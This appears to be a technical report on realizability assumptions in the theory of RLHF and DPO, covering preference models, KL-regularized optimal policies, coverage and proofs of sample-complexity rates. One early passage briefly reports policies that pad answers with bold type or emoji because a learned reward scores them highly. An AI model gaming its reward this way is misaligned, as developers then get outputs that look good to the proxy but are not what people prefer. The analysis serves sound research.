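# Realizability assumptions in the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what fails without them

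## Learning from comparisons, and what a guarantee about it says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. After many such choices, an algorithm adjusts the model to write more of what people pick. Theorists study whether this procedure ends with a good model and how many choices it needs. Most of their proofs assume realizability, which means that the learner can exactly represent what it has to learn. This is either the reward function (a score for every possible answer, which explains people's choices) or the best policy (the best way of answering).

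### Choices and rewards

A prompt x is the text a model receives, and a response y is the text it returns. A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, with π(y|x) the probability of answering x with y. A language model is therefore a policy. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that its developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The developers sample two responses to a prompt, typically from π_ref, and a person chooses between them. The data consist of n such comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives the usual reason for asking for choices rather than scores, which is that annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to score one.

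An algorithm cannot maximize a pile of choices, so the theory needs a model of how people choose. The standard one goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It supposes that each response has a true reward r*(x, y), and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each is chosen half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen 73 percent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is chosen 95 percent of the time. The formula holds only if the probabilities in every comparison depend on a single number for each response, and real preferences can violate that condition.

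The formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt, and subtracting 2 from the reward of every response to another, changes no choice probability. Even unlimited data can therefore determine r* only up to a constant shift for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two reward functions that differ by such a shift have the same optimal policy, since a policy only chooses among responses to a given prompt. Theorists remove the ambiguity by convention. For example, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, require the rewards of the candidate responses to each prompt to sum to zero in the simplest case they treat. The ambiguity does not extend to the reward's scale, because doubling every reward changes the probabilities.

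### The two stages of RLHF

In the first stage the learner picks a reward model r from a class F of candidate functions, for example all the functions that a given network can compute as its weights vary. It picks the one under which the recorded choices are most probable, which means minimizing

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where the sum runs over the comparisons, y_w is the response that the person chose and y_l the one that lost. Call the result r̂.

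The second stage looks for a policy with high reward that stays near the reference. If the learner knew r*, it would maximize the KL-regularized value

J(π) = E[ r*(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

with x drawn from the prompts and y from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average, over the same draws, of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that π_ref rarely gives. Since r* is unknown, the learner maximizes the same expression with r̂ in its place, over a class Π of policies, usually with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization.

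The penalty is useful in practice because comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and r̂ can be badly wrong away from them. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions policies that fill their answers with bold type or emoji because the learned reward scores these highly. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref, where the reward model has training data.

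### The best policy in closed form

The regularized problem has an explicit solution, and a good deal of the later theory hangs on how one obtains it. Define, for each prompt,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r*(x, y)/β )

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r*(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r*(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

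Put this expression into J. The terms in π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β E[ log Z(x) ] − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So J is largest at π*. For short, we write π* ∝ π_ref exp(r*/β).

That last step maximizes over all policies, and Rafailov and colleagues state that their derivation is for "a general non-parametric policy class". A network with a fixed number of weights does not give such a class. If Π leaves out π*, the learner cannot output π*, even though it is still a well-defined policy.

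Everything before that step is algebra and holds for any π at all, inside Π or outside it. Subtracting J(π) from J(π*) gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

A policy π loses value, relative to the optimal policy, equal to exactly β times its divergence from that policy. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the same identity for problems with many successive decisions and traces it to papers from 2017 and 2020. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) has a version for a fixed number of steps. Both versions sum the divergences at each step along the path that π itself takes, so they fit language models, which write a response one token at a time.

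Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, π_ref chooses each half the time, and β = 1. Then π* gives the better response 73 percent of the time, and J(π*) = 0.620. The reference policy has J = 0.5, a loss of 0.120, which matches the identity because KL(π_ref‖π*), computed directly, is also 0.120. A policy that always gives the better response has J = 1 − log 2 = 0.307, which is worse than the reference. With β = 0.1, that policy is better than the reference and π* gives the better response more than 99.99 percent of the time, so "optimal" in these theorems means optimal for a particular β.

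### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. (It learns from human feedback too, but theorists who compare the methods often keep the name RLHF for the two-stage procedure.) Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for r* in terms of π* and substituted it into the Bradley–Terry model. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

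P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

The choice probabilities now depend on the optimal policy and the reference alone. DPO replaces π* with the policy π in training and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices, that is, it minimizes

L_DPO(π) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

This is the first-stage loss of RLHF with the reward model replaced by β log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward of π. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

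The replacement is sound if π* belongs to Π. With enough comparisons of enough different responses, the policy that best explains the choices is then π*. If π* lies outside Π, the loss still has a minimizer in Π, but the derivation gives no reason to expect that minimizer to have the highest J in Π. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses no generality, in the sense that every reward function is, up to a shift for each prompt, the implicit reward of some policy. That policy may lie outside Π, because the theorem covers all policies, not just those a particular network can express.

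### Two kinds of error

F and Π are hypothesis classes, the sets of functions or policies that a learner can output. Suppose, to take an artificially poor example, that F contains only rewards that are linear in the length of the response, while people prefer answers of medium length. The learner then makes two kinds of error. With few comparisons it misjudges the slope of the line, and this estimation error shrinks as data accumulate. The true reward is hump-shaped, and its distance from the nearest straight line is approximation error, which more comparisons cannot reduce.

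Theorists measure that distance in different ways. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest difference between r* and its best approximation over all prompts and responses. A richer class reduces the distance but takes more data to search, and the bounds of Zhao and colleagues grow with the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F.

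### How to read a guarantee

A typical theorem bounds the suboptimality gap, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned policy π̂, both under the true reward. The regularized gap J(π*) − J(π̂) includes the KL penalty. The unregularized gap compares expected reward alone, and its benchmark is the policy with the highest reward, however far it is from π_ref. Nika and colleagues define both gaps and keep the difference between them as a separate term. This is worth copying because the regularized gap can be small while the unregularized gap is large when β is large.

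The bound usually holds with high probability over the draw of the data, and it shrinks at some rate as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Suppose the bound on the gap is 0.2 with 10,000 comparisons, and the developers increase the number to 1 million. The bound falls to 0.02 if the rate is 1/√n and to 0.002 if it is 1/n. At the slower rate, reaching 0.002 would take 100 million comparisons. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a gap of at most ε, which is proportional to 1/ε² at the slower rate and to 1/ε at the faster one.

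Earlier analyses of KL-regularized RLHF gave a rate of 1/ε², the same as without the penalty. Zhao and colleagues proved a rate of 1/ε for sufficiently small ε, under realizability and coverage, for a scheme that collects some of its comparisons from an intermediate policy. The KL identity explains the improvement. A KL divergence is quadratic near its minimum, so halving a small error in the reward cuts the gap to about a quarter. Liu finds the same two regimes in multi-step problems where the rewards are known and the learner has to estimate how actions change the state. The error falls like 1/√n until it is about the size of β, and like 1/n after that. The 1/ε rate therefore applies to the regularized gap at a fixed β. If the penalty is used only to approach the highest unregularized reward, β has to shrink along with ε, and Liu shows that this brings back the 1/ε² rate.

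Rates also omit constants, which can dominate a bound at realistic n. The preference bound of Zhao and colleagues includes a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward; at B = 10 this factor is about 22,000. For linear models with d features, Nika and colleagues obtain bounds of √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO, up to further factors. The DPO expression shrinks faster as n grows, but with d = 1,000 and β = 0.1 it becomes smaller than the RLHF expression only after 100,000 comparisons.

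One of these hidden factors is coverage, which describes how well the data include the responses that π* and π̂ produce. The learner fits the reward on the responses in the data, but the gap depends on the reward's accuracy on the responses those two policies produce. When comparisons come from π_ref, a common measure of coverage is the largest value of the density ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses. A ratio of 1,000 could mean that the best policy gives some response one time in ten while the reference gives it one time in 10,000, so 10,000 sampled responses to that prompt would contain it about once. The closed form implies that this ratio cannot exceed e^(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1 this bound is again about 22,000, which is too large to ensure good coverage.

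Zhao and colleagues also use a measure based on the reward class instead of policies. It measures how far two members of F can disagree about a single response, relative to their average disagreement on the data. It is large when two reward functions are similar on every sampled response but differ sharply elsewhere. Poor coverage harms learning even when the model is right. Han and colleagues ran simulations in which the true policy belonged to the class by construction. When they drew pairs from a very uneven reference policy and the differences in reward were small, the learned policy did poorly and improved little with more comparisons.

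Developers have at least some control over coverage, since they choose which responses to show people. Realizability, the assumption that the model class contains the truth, is harder to arrange. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, observe that theoretical studies commonly assume it but that it often fails in practice. They point to a well-known 2022 system that trained a 175-billion-parameter policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Since there is no assurance that realizability holds for language models, it matters how much of a guarantee remains when it fails.

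## The forms the assumption takes

Theorists use the word realizability for four different conditions, which concern the reward, the policy, the choice probabilities and, in problems with several successive decisions, the value functions. A learner can satisfy one condition and violate another, so it matters which one a theorem assumes.

### Four definitions

Reward realizability is the condition r* ∈ F, meaning that some setting of the reward model's weights gives every response its true reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't affect comparisons between them, so it is enough if F contains r*(x, y) + c(x) for some function c. Nika and colleagues assume that "the ground-truth reward function is linear and realizable". Their F consists of functions r(x, y) = ωᵀφ(x, y), where φ lists d_R numerical features of the prompt and response and ω is a vector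 of weights with bounded length. This is a strong claim about people, because it requires them to value responses with the same features equally and requires that value to be a weighted sum of the features.

Policy realizability is the condition π* ∈ Π. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) states it as "The policy class Π contains the optimal policy", where Π is intended to be a class of language models with a fixed architecture and variable weights. The paper defines the optimal policy as the one in Π with the highest regularized value, which makes the assumption true of any class that has a best member. But it also uses the identity between r* and β log(π*/π_ref), which holds for the best policy over all policies. The assumption only has content if π* means this second policy, as it does throughout this report.

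Preference realizability assumes that the learner can represent the true choice probabilities. Let P*(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) be the true probability that a person prefers y₁, and let 𝒫 be the set of probability functions that the learner can output. The assumption is then P* ∈ 𝒫. If the learner uses the Bradley–Terry model, 𝒫 consists of the functions σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) with r in F. In that case, the assumption requires that some reward generates people's choices through the logistic formula and that F contains this reward. When the first requirement holds, preference realizability is equivalent to reward realizability, because σ maps different reward differences to different probabilities.

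The first claim can fail even though a true reward exists. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, for example, replaces σ with the normal distribution function. If people follow this model and three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, they prefer the first to the second 84.1 percent of the time, and the second to the third equally often. A Bradley–Terry model that fits both rates predicts that they prefer the first to the third 96.6 percent of the time, but the true rate is 97.7 percent. The error is small here, but no choice of F removes it. A learner could instead model P* directly, as a function of both responses that need not come from any reward.

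The fourth form applies to reinforcement learning with many steps. A state s records everything that has happened so far, and an action a is the next decision. Let q*(s, a) be the highest regularized value that a learner can still obtain after taking a in s. Value realizability is the condition q* ∈ 𝒬 for a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions. Many algorithms estimate q* by working backwards. They take a candidate f, compute from it the best regularized value at the next state, and add the immediate reward. Call the resulting function Tf. Completeness is the condition that Tf ∈ 𝒬 for every f ∈ 𝒬. With a fixed number of steps, completeness implies value realizability, because applying T enough times turns any candidate into q*, but value realizability does not imply completeness. Unlike the other conditions, completeness can fail when the class is enlarged, because the class must then also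 contain Tf for every new function f.

One standard way to secure completeness is to assume a linear Markov decision process, which Bose and colleagues use as a special case. In it, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. Tf is then linear in those features for any f, so the class of all linear functions is complete. This assumption is of little help for text. When a language model adds a token (a word or piece of a word), each pair of old text and new token produces a different new text. No row of the transition table is a linear combination of other rows, so d must be at least the number of these pairs, and the linear model is equivalent to a table with one entry for every possible piece of text.

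### Who assumes what

Shi and colleagues describe realizability as the key assumption behind both RLHF, where it applies to the reward, and DPO, where it applies to the optimal policy. They list five theoretical studies from 2024 to 2026 that assume it, and four variants of DPO whose designers used it to derive their loss functions. They also cite a 2023 analysis of RLHF by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, which assumes that r* belongs to a linear class, as Nika and colleagues do.

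Even authors who study failures tend to relax one form at a time. Nika and colleagues devote a section to rewards outside F but still assume that the optimal policy is in Π. The first extension they propose in their conclusion is to "relax the assumptions made on policy and reward classes". Shi and colleagues treat all four combinations of r* inside or outside F and π* inside or outside Π. Their comparison of the four cases assumes unlimited data, though, and their main results on limited data assume that both the reward and the policy are realizable.

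### From rewards to policies and back

Reward and policy realizability look like separate conditions because F and Π are separate classes. Every policy has an implicit reward, however, so Π brings a reward class of its own:

F_Π = { β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) : π ∈ Π }.

Π contains π* exactly when F_Π contains r* up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. If π* ∈ Π, the closed form gives its implicit reward as r*(x, y) − β log Z(x), which differs from r* only by a function of x. Conversely, suppose some π in Π has implicit reward r*(x, y) + c(x). Then π(y|x) equals π_ref(y|x) exp(r*(x, y)/β) times a factor that depends only on x. Probabilities sum to one, so this factor must be 1/Z(x), and π is π*.

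Policy realizability is therefore reward realizability for the class F_Π, and it implies nothing about the class F of a separately trained reward model. Shi and colleagues give an example in which either assumption can hold without the other. Three responses have true rewards 1, 1 and 0, the reference policy chooses each with probability 1/3, and the features of the third response lie halfway between those of the first two. Any linear reward then gives the third response the average of the other two rewards, so it cannot produce 1, 1 and 0, even after a constant shift. If F is linear and Π contains all distributions over the three responses, π* ∈ Π but r* ∉ F. The reverse holds, with r* ∈ F but π* ∉ Π, if F is unrestricted and the log-probabilities of the policies in Π are linear in the same features.

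Nika and colleagues give a condition under which realizability does carry over from F to Π. Their policies are loglinear, which means that

π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp( θᵀψ(x, y) ),

where ψ lists d_P policy features and θ is a vector of weights. Their Lemma 4.1 assumes that r* is linear in the reward features φ, that π_ref is itself loglinear with some weights θ_ref, and that the policy features span the reward features. They state the last condition in terms of the column spaces of two feature matrices. What the proof uses is that each reward feature, as a function of (x, y), is a linear combination of policy features. The lemma concludes that π* is loglinear, and the reason is short. Since π* ∝ π_ref exp(r*/β), its exponent is

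θ_refᵀψ(x, y) + ωᵀφ(x, y)/β.

Replace each reward feature by its combination of policy features, and the whole exponent is linear in ψ.

If reward depends on politeness, for example, the policy features must make it possible to compute politeness, though they can include other things too. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since only r*, up to a shift for each prompt, has to lie in the span. The assumption about π_ref matters because π* keeps whatever patterns π_ref has. Shi and colleagues avoid the assumption in their linear examples by building π_ref into the class, with π_θ ∝ π_ref exp(θᵀψ).

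The published proof omits the factor 1/β. The omission doesn't affect the spans, but it matters because Nika and colleagues also require the length of θ to be at most B. Suppose politeness has weight 1 in the reward. At β = 0.1 the best policy adds 10 to the reference policy's weight on politeness, and at β = 0.01 it adds 100. For a fixed B, π* falls outside the class when β is small enough. Policy realizability therefore depends on β and π_ref as well as on the class, while reward realizability does not depend on β or π_ref.

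A tabular class has a separate free parameter for every prompt and response. It contains every reward function or every policy, so r* ∈ F and π* ∈ Π always hold, and a table of values for every state and action is also complete. The original derivation of DPO covers all policies, so it did not need realizability as a separate assumption. For preferences, the table must have an entry for each pair of responses, because a table of rewards cannot represent choices that do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, and a table gives no information about a response until it appears in a comparison. Theorists use smaller classes so that the learner can generalize, but a smaller class may not contain r* or π*, so realizability has to be assumed.

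### Why the forms separate for models that write token by token

A language model computes the probability of each next token given the prompt and the text so far, and the probability of a complete response is the product of these probabilities. To represent π*, the model must compute each next-token distribution correctly.

Take a response of two tokens, a and then b, and leave out the prompt. The probability that π* starts with a is the sum of its probabilities for all responses that start with a, so

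π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) Σ_b π_ref(b|a) exp( r*(a, b)/β ).

The reward of a response now appears inside an average over everything the reference might write after a. Shi and colleagues, building on a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others, state the general version. Write y_<t for the tokens before position t and y_≤t for the tokens up to and including it. Then

π*(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) exp( q*(y_t | x, y_<t)/β ),

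where q* follows a recursion that starts from the end of the response:

q*(y_t | x, y_<t) = r*(x, y) if y_t ends the response;

q*(y_t | x, y_<t) = β log Σ_s π_ref(s | x, y_≤t) exp( q*(s | x, y_≤t)/β ) otherwise.

The sum runs over all possible next tokens s. This q* is the value function defined above, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. It is a "soft" value because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials lies between an average and a maximum. For large β, q* is close to the average reward of completions drawn from the reference, and for small β it is close to the highest reward that a completion can still get.

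A simple reward can lead to a complicated q*. Suppose, for example, that the first token is A, B or C, and the reference policy generates each with probability 1/3. The second token is "good" or "bad", and the reward is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", regardless of the first token. The reference policy generates "good" with probability 0.9 after A, 0.5 after B and 0.1 after C. At β = 1, the recursion gives q*(A) = log(0.1 + 0.9e) = 0.935, and the other values follow in the same way.

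| First token | Chance that the reference continues with "good" | q* at β = 1 | Probability under π* at β = 1 | q* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.935 | 0.457 | 0.989 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.333 | 0.931 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.210 | 0.770 |

The reward doesn't depend on the first token, but the best policy favors A because the reference policy is likely to follow it with a good second token. A reward model needs only one weight, on the feature "the second token is good", even with 50,000 possible first tokens. The policy needs a separate value for each first token, and these values depend on π_ref and β.

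A policy with the same single feature multiplies the reference's odds of "good" by e^θ at the second token and leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged. With θ = 1 it matches π* at the second token, but it still picks A, B and C equally often. This θ gives the highest regularized value in the class, 0.571, compared with 0.620 for π* and 0.5 for the reference. So r* ∈ F and π* ∉ Π, although both classes use the same feature.

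This is consistent with the equivalence between policy and reward realizability, because F_Π differs from F here. The probabilities of the second token must sum to one after each first token, and this normalization subtracts an amount from the implicit reward that depends on the first token. At θ = 1, the response "A good" has implicit reward 0.065 and "C good" has 0.841, although their true rewards are equal. Adding a constant for each prompt cannot remove this difference, because both responses answer the same prompt.

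If Π contains π*, the log-ratios of π* also determine q*. Shi and colleagues show that summing β log(π*/π_ref) over the tokens written so far gives q* minus β log Z(x). For token A, this is log(0.457/0.333) = 0.315, or 0.935 − 0.620. Bose and colleagues accordingly describe policy realizability as equivalent to "a form of reward/value realizability".

Nika and colleagues find a similar separation in a more general multi-step problem with deterministic transitions. They replace policies with occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and action. In this setting, whether realizability carries over from the reward depends both on whether the policy features span the reward features and on the reward features expected later under the optimal policy. A theorist therefore cannot verify the condition from the two feature lists alone.

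Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy model is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size, which they offer as a reason small reward models often work acceptably while policies have to be large. The recursion proves only that q* depends on the reference as well as on the reward, not that q* is always harder to represent. If the reference produced "good" equally often after A, B and C, q* would be the same for all three and the one-weight policy class would contain π*. The argument also relies on r* being simple, for which they cite an experiment by Yao and others. In that experiment, an effective reward model used only 4.2 to 7.5 percent of the features of a network that had already been trained as a reward model. This suggests that the last step from features to reward is simple, but it doesn't show how complicated the features themselves have to be. A reward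 for correct mathematical proofs, for example, could be very hard to compute.

### Conditions that are easy to confuse with realizability

Realizability is a separate assumption from coverage, which concerns the data rather than the class. The simulations of Han and colleagues showed that learning can go badly under poor coverage even when the class contains the truth. Conversely, in the example with rewards 1, 1 and 0, the linear class would not contain r* even if developers compared every pair a million times. Bose and colleagues analyze a learner that combines stored comparisons with new ones. They assume policy realizability but place no condition on how well the stored data cover good responses. Poor coverage only increases a coefficient in their bound.

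They also assume that density ratios in the class are bounded. For every π in Π and every response, the absolute value of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must be at most V_max/β, for some V_max. A class containing only π_ref satisfies this with V_max = 0, but it contains π* only if all responses to a given prompt have equal rewards. The class of all policies contains π* but violates the bound for every V_max, because some policies give zero probability to a response that the reference can give. Realizability and the bound can also conflict. In the earlier case of two responses with rewards 1 and 0, β = 1 and a reference that gives them equal probability, the log-ratios of π* are 0.380 and −0.620, so enforcing V_max = 0.5 would remove π* from the class. Setting V_max to the full range of the reward always avoids this.

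Realizability also does not imply that training finds the right weights. A network may be able to represent π* while gradient descent ends at a different policy. In the linear example, by contrast, gradient descent can find the minimum because the loss is convex, but r* is not in the class. Nika and colleagues first assume an oracle that solves each optimization problem exactly, and then replace it with gradient methods. For the reward model, their bound on the squared distance to the best weights for the data shrinks like (1 − 1/n)^t after t steps, where n is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound takes about 23,000 steps to shrink tenfold. Shi and colleagues also assume unlimited data when they use the phrase "exact optimization", whereas Nika and colleagues keep n finite.

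Realizability allows inconsistent labels, since the Bradley–Terry model itself has people choosing the worse response some of the time. Perfectly consistent labels violate the assumption: if people always chose the better response, the choice probabilities would be 0 and 1, which no finite rewards can produce. A learner with an unrestricted reward class would then push the rewards apart without limit. Some kinds of noise also break the assumption. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model for rewards 2, 1 and 0 but press the wrong button one time in ten. They will be recorded as choosing the first response over the second 68.5 percent of the time, and the second over the third equally often. A Bradley–Terry model that fits those two figures predicts that they will choose the first over the third 82.5 percent of the time, but the recorded share would be 80.5 percent.

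## Where the assumption enters a proof, and the rates it buys

In a typical proof that RLHF finds a good policy, reward realizability justifies a single inequality near the start. The later steps are valid whether or not the reward class contains r*. This is easiest to see for a finite reward class, where the proof is short.

### The proof for a finite class

Let F be a finite set of reward functions with values between 0 and B, and suppose that r* is in F. Developers draw each prompt at random and two responses to it independently from π_ref, and a person chooses between the responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Let P_r(o) be the probability of the recorded choice o under reward function r. The learner outputs the r̂ in F that makes the n recorded choices most probable. For the second stage, assume, as Zhao and colleagues do, that the learner solves the optimization problem exactly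 and obtains π̂ ∝ π_ref exp(r̂/β).

Step 1 compares r̂ with the truth. Define

S(r) = Σ log( P_r(o_i)/P_r*(o_i) ),

which is the log-likelihood of r minus that of r*. No function in F has a higher likelihood than r̂, and r* is in F. Therefore S(r̂) ≥ 0.

Step 2 turns this into a bound on the predicted choice probabilities. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q over the possible choices is

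H²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ_o √( P(o) Q(o) ).

It is 0 when P and Q agree and 1 when no choice is possible under both. Let h²(r) be the average of H²(P_r, P_r*) over the prompts and pairs that developers sample. Now fix one r, and let o come from P_r*. The mean of √( P_r(o)/P_r*(o) ) is then Σ_o √( P_r(o) P_r*(o) ), which averages to 1 − h²(r) over prompts and pairs. The comparisons are independent, so

E[ exp( S(r)/2 ) ] = (1 − h²(r))^n ≤ exp( −n h²(r) ).

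A wrong reward function thus tends to fall further behind the truth with every comparison, and it can only be ahead by luck. Markov's inequality limits the luck. With probability at least 1 − δ/|F|,

S(r)/2 ≤ −n h²(r) + log( |F|/δ ).

The |F| failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for every r in F at once. It then holds for r̂, and step 1 makes the left side non-negative. Hence

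h²(r̂) ≤ log( |F|/δ )/n.

With a million candidate functions, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the right side is 0.0018. The root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true choice probabilities is then at most about 6 percentage points.

Step 3 recovers differences in reward from choice probabilities by inverting the logistic function σ. Where σ is nearly flat, a tiny error in probability corresponds to a large error in reward. A response whose reward is higher by 9 loses about 12 comparisons in 100,000, and one whose reward is higher by 10 loses about 5, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell these two cases apart. Let κ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B), which is 1 divided by the slope of σ at B. Write Δ* for the true difference in reward between the two responses in a pair and Δ̂ for the difference under r̂. A short calculation with the formula for H² gives

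E[ (Δ̂ − Δ*)² ] ≤ 8κ h²(r̂) ≤ 8κ log( |F|/δ )/n.

At B = 1, κ is about 5, and in the example above the root-mean-square error is at most 0.27. At B = 10, κ is about 22,000 and the bound is 18, which is useless because the rewards only range from 0 to 10.

Step 4 uses the error bound under π_ref to bound the error under other policies, including π* and π̂. Let g be r̂ − r*, shifted for each prompt so that its average under π_ref is zero. The mean of g² under π_ref is half the mean squared error in reward differences, so it is at most 4κ log(|F|/δ)/n. The other policies are those optimal for the rewards (1 − t)r* + t r̂, with t from 0 to 1, where t = 0 gives π* and t = 1 gives π̂. If the density ratio of each of these policies to π_ref is at most C, the mean of g² under any of them is at most C times its mean under π_ref.

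Step 5 bounds the gap. Let Ĵ be the regularized value computed with r̂ instead of r*. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ] + [ Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The other two add up to the mean of g under π̂ minus its mean under π*, and step 4 bounds both. The result is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4 √( C κ log( |F|/δ )/n ).

This is the 1/√n rate. The KL identity gives a faster one. The gap equals β KL(π̂‖π*), and for two policies of this exponential form the divergence is at most half the largest variance of (r̂ − r*)/β under the policies between them. Therefore

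J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 C κ log( |F|/δ )/(βn).

Both bounds hold under the same conditions, so the smaller one applies. For a million functions, δ = 0.01, B = 1, C = 10 and β = 0.1 they are:

| Comparisons | Bound of order 1/√n | Bound of order 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 1.87 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.019 |

At 10,000 comparisons neither bound is useful, because a learner that ignored the data and kept π_ref would have a gap of at most 1.

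Step 1 is the step that fails without realizability. If F does not contain r*, nothing prevents the truth from having a higher likelihood than every candidate, and S(r̂) can be negative. The inequality in step 2 still holds for each r, but it now gives

h²(r̂) ≤ log( |F|/δ )/n − S(r̂)/(2n).

When every candidate predicts the choices worse than r* does, S(r̂) falls roughly in proportion to n, so the last term approaches a positive constant. Steps 3 to 5 still hold and carry this constant through to the gap.

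The proof did not need to assume policy realizability separately, because the second stage could output any policy. If the second stage instead searches a restricted class Π, the middle bracket in step 5 is guaranteed to be at most zero only when π* ∈ Π. A proof for DPO has no separate reward class, so π* ∈ Π replaces r* ∈ F in step 1.

### Infinite classes and pessimism

Reward models have continuous weights, so F is usually infinite. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) covers general reward classes by replacing |F| with a bracketing number, the number of pairs of functions, one slightly above the other, needed to enclose the choice probabilities of every r in F. For linear rewards with d features and brackets of width 1/n, the logarithm of this number is of order d log n. With a million comparisons, a linear class with 1,000 features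 therefore counts roughly like a finite class of e^13,800 functions. The paper measures error in choice probabilities by total variation instead of Hellinger distance, and its sample complexity grows with κ² where the calculation above has κ.

Zhan and colleagues also change the learner. The proof above needs the data to cover π̂ as well as π*, and π̂ may favor responses whose reward the learner has overestimated. Their learner keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over this set. This rule, called pessimistic, needs the data to cover only the policy the learner is supposed to match. Their gap is of order C_r κ √(log N/n), where N is the bracketing number and C_r compares the reward error under that policy with the error on the data, for the worst function in F.

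The proof of this version uses realizability twice. It first cites the assumption to ensure that the set contains r*, since otherwise the worst-case value over the set could exceed the true value. It also needs every function in the set to predict the choices nearly as well as r*, which holds only because r̂ has at least the likelihood of r*, as in step 1. Both uses are needed for the corollary that the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that produced the data, when the learner measures value relative to that policy. This guarantee is also lost if r* is not in the class.

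Even under realizability, the kind of coverage matters. Zhan and colleagues construct problems in which the data cover every step and learning is still impossible. In a two-token version, the data contain only the responses "ab" and "ba". One candidate reward function gives a point for each a, and the other gives a point for each b. Both functions give every response in the data one point, so people choose at random and no number of comparisons can separate the candidates. The best response is "aa" under the first function and "bb" under the second, each worth two points. Under at least one of the functions, any policy averages at least one point less than the best response. F contains the true reward function here, and the data contain both tokens in both positions, but they don't cover the whole responses "aa" and "bb".

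The argument also works with least squares instead of likelihood. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) assumes preference realizability for choices between sequences of actions and fits the choice probabilities by least squares. Step 1 then becomes the claim that the fitted function's squared error on the data is no larger than the true function's, which again requires the true function to be a candidate. The paper also has to assume that some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy, because preferences without a reward could be circular. The learner collects comparisons as it runs, and its average loss per round falls like 1/√K after K rounds.

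### Rates for linear rewards

The best-known rate is for rewards that are linear in fixed features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take features of length at most L and weights of length at most W. They bound the error of the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ in a norm that the data define. In this norm an error counts heavily if it lies in a direction in which the compared responses often differ, and hardly at all if they never differ in it. With high probability the error is of order √(d/n)/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences in reward. This slope is again exponentially small in the reward range. (For pairs they print an exponent of LW, though differences can reach 2LW, the exponent in their theorem on longer rankings.)

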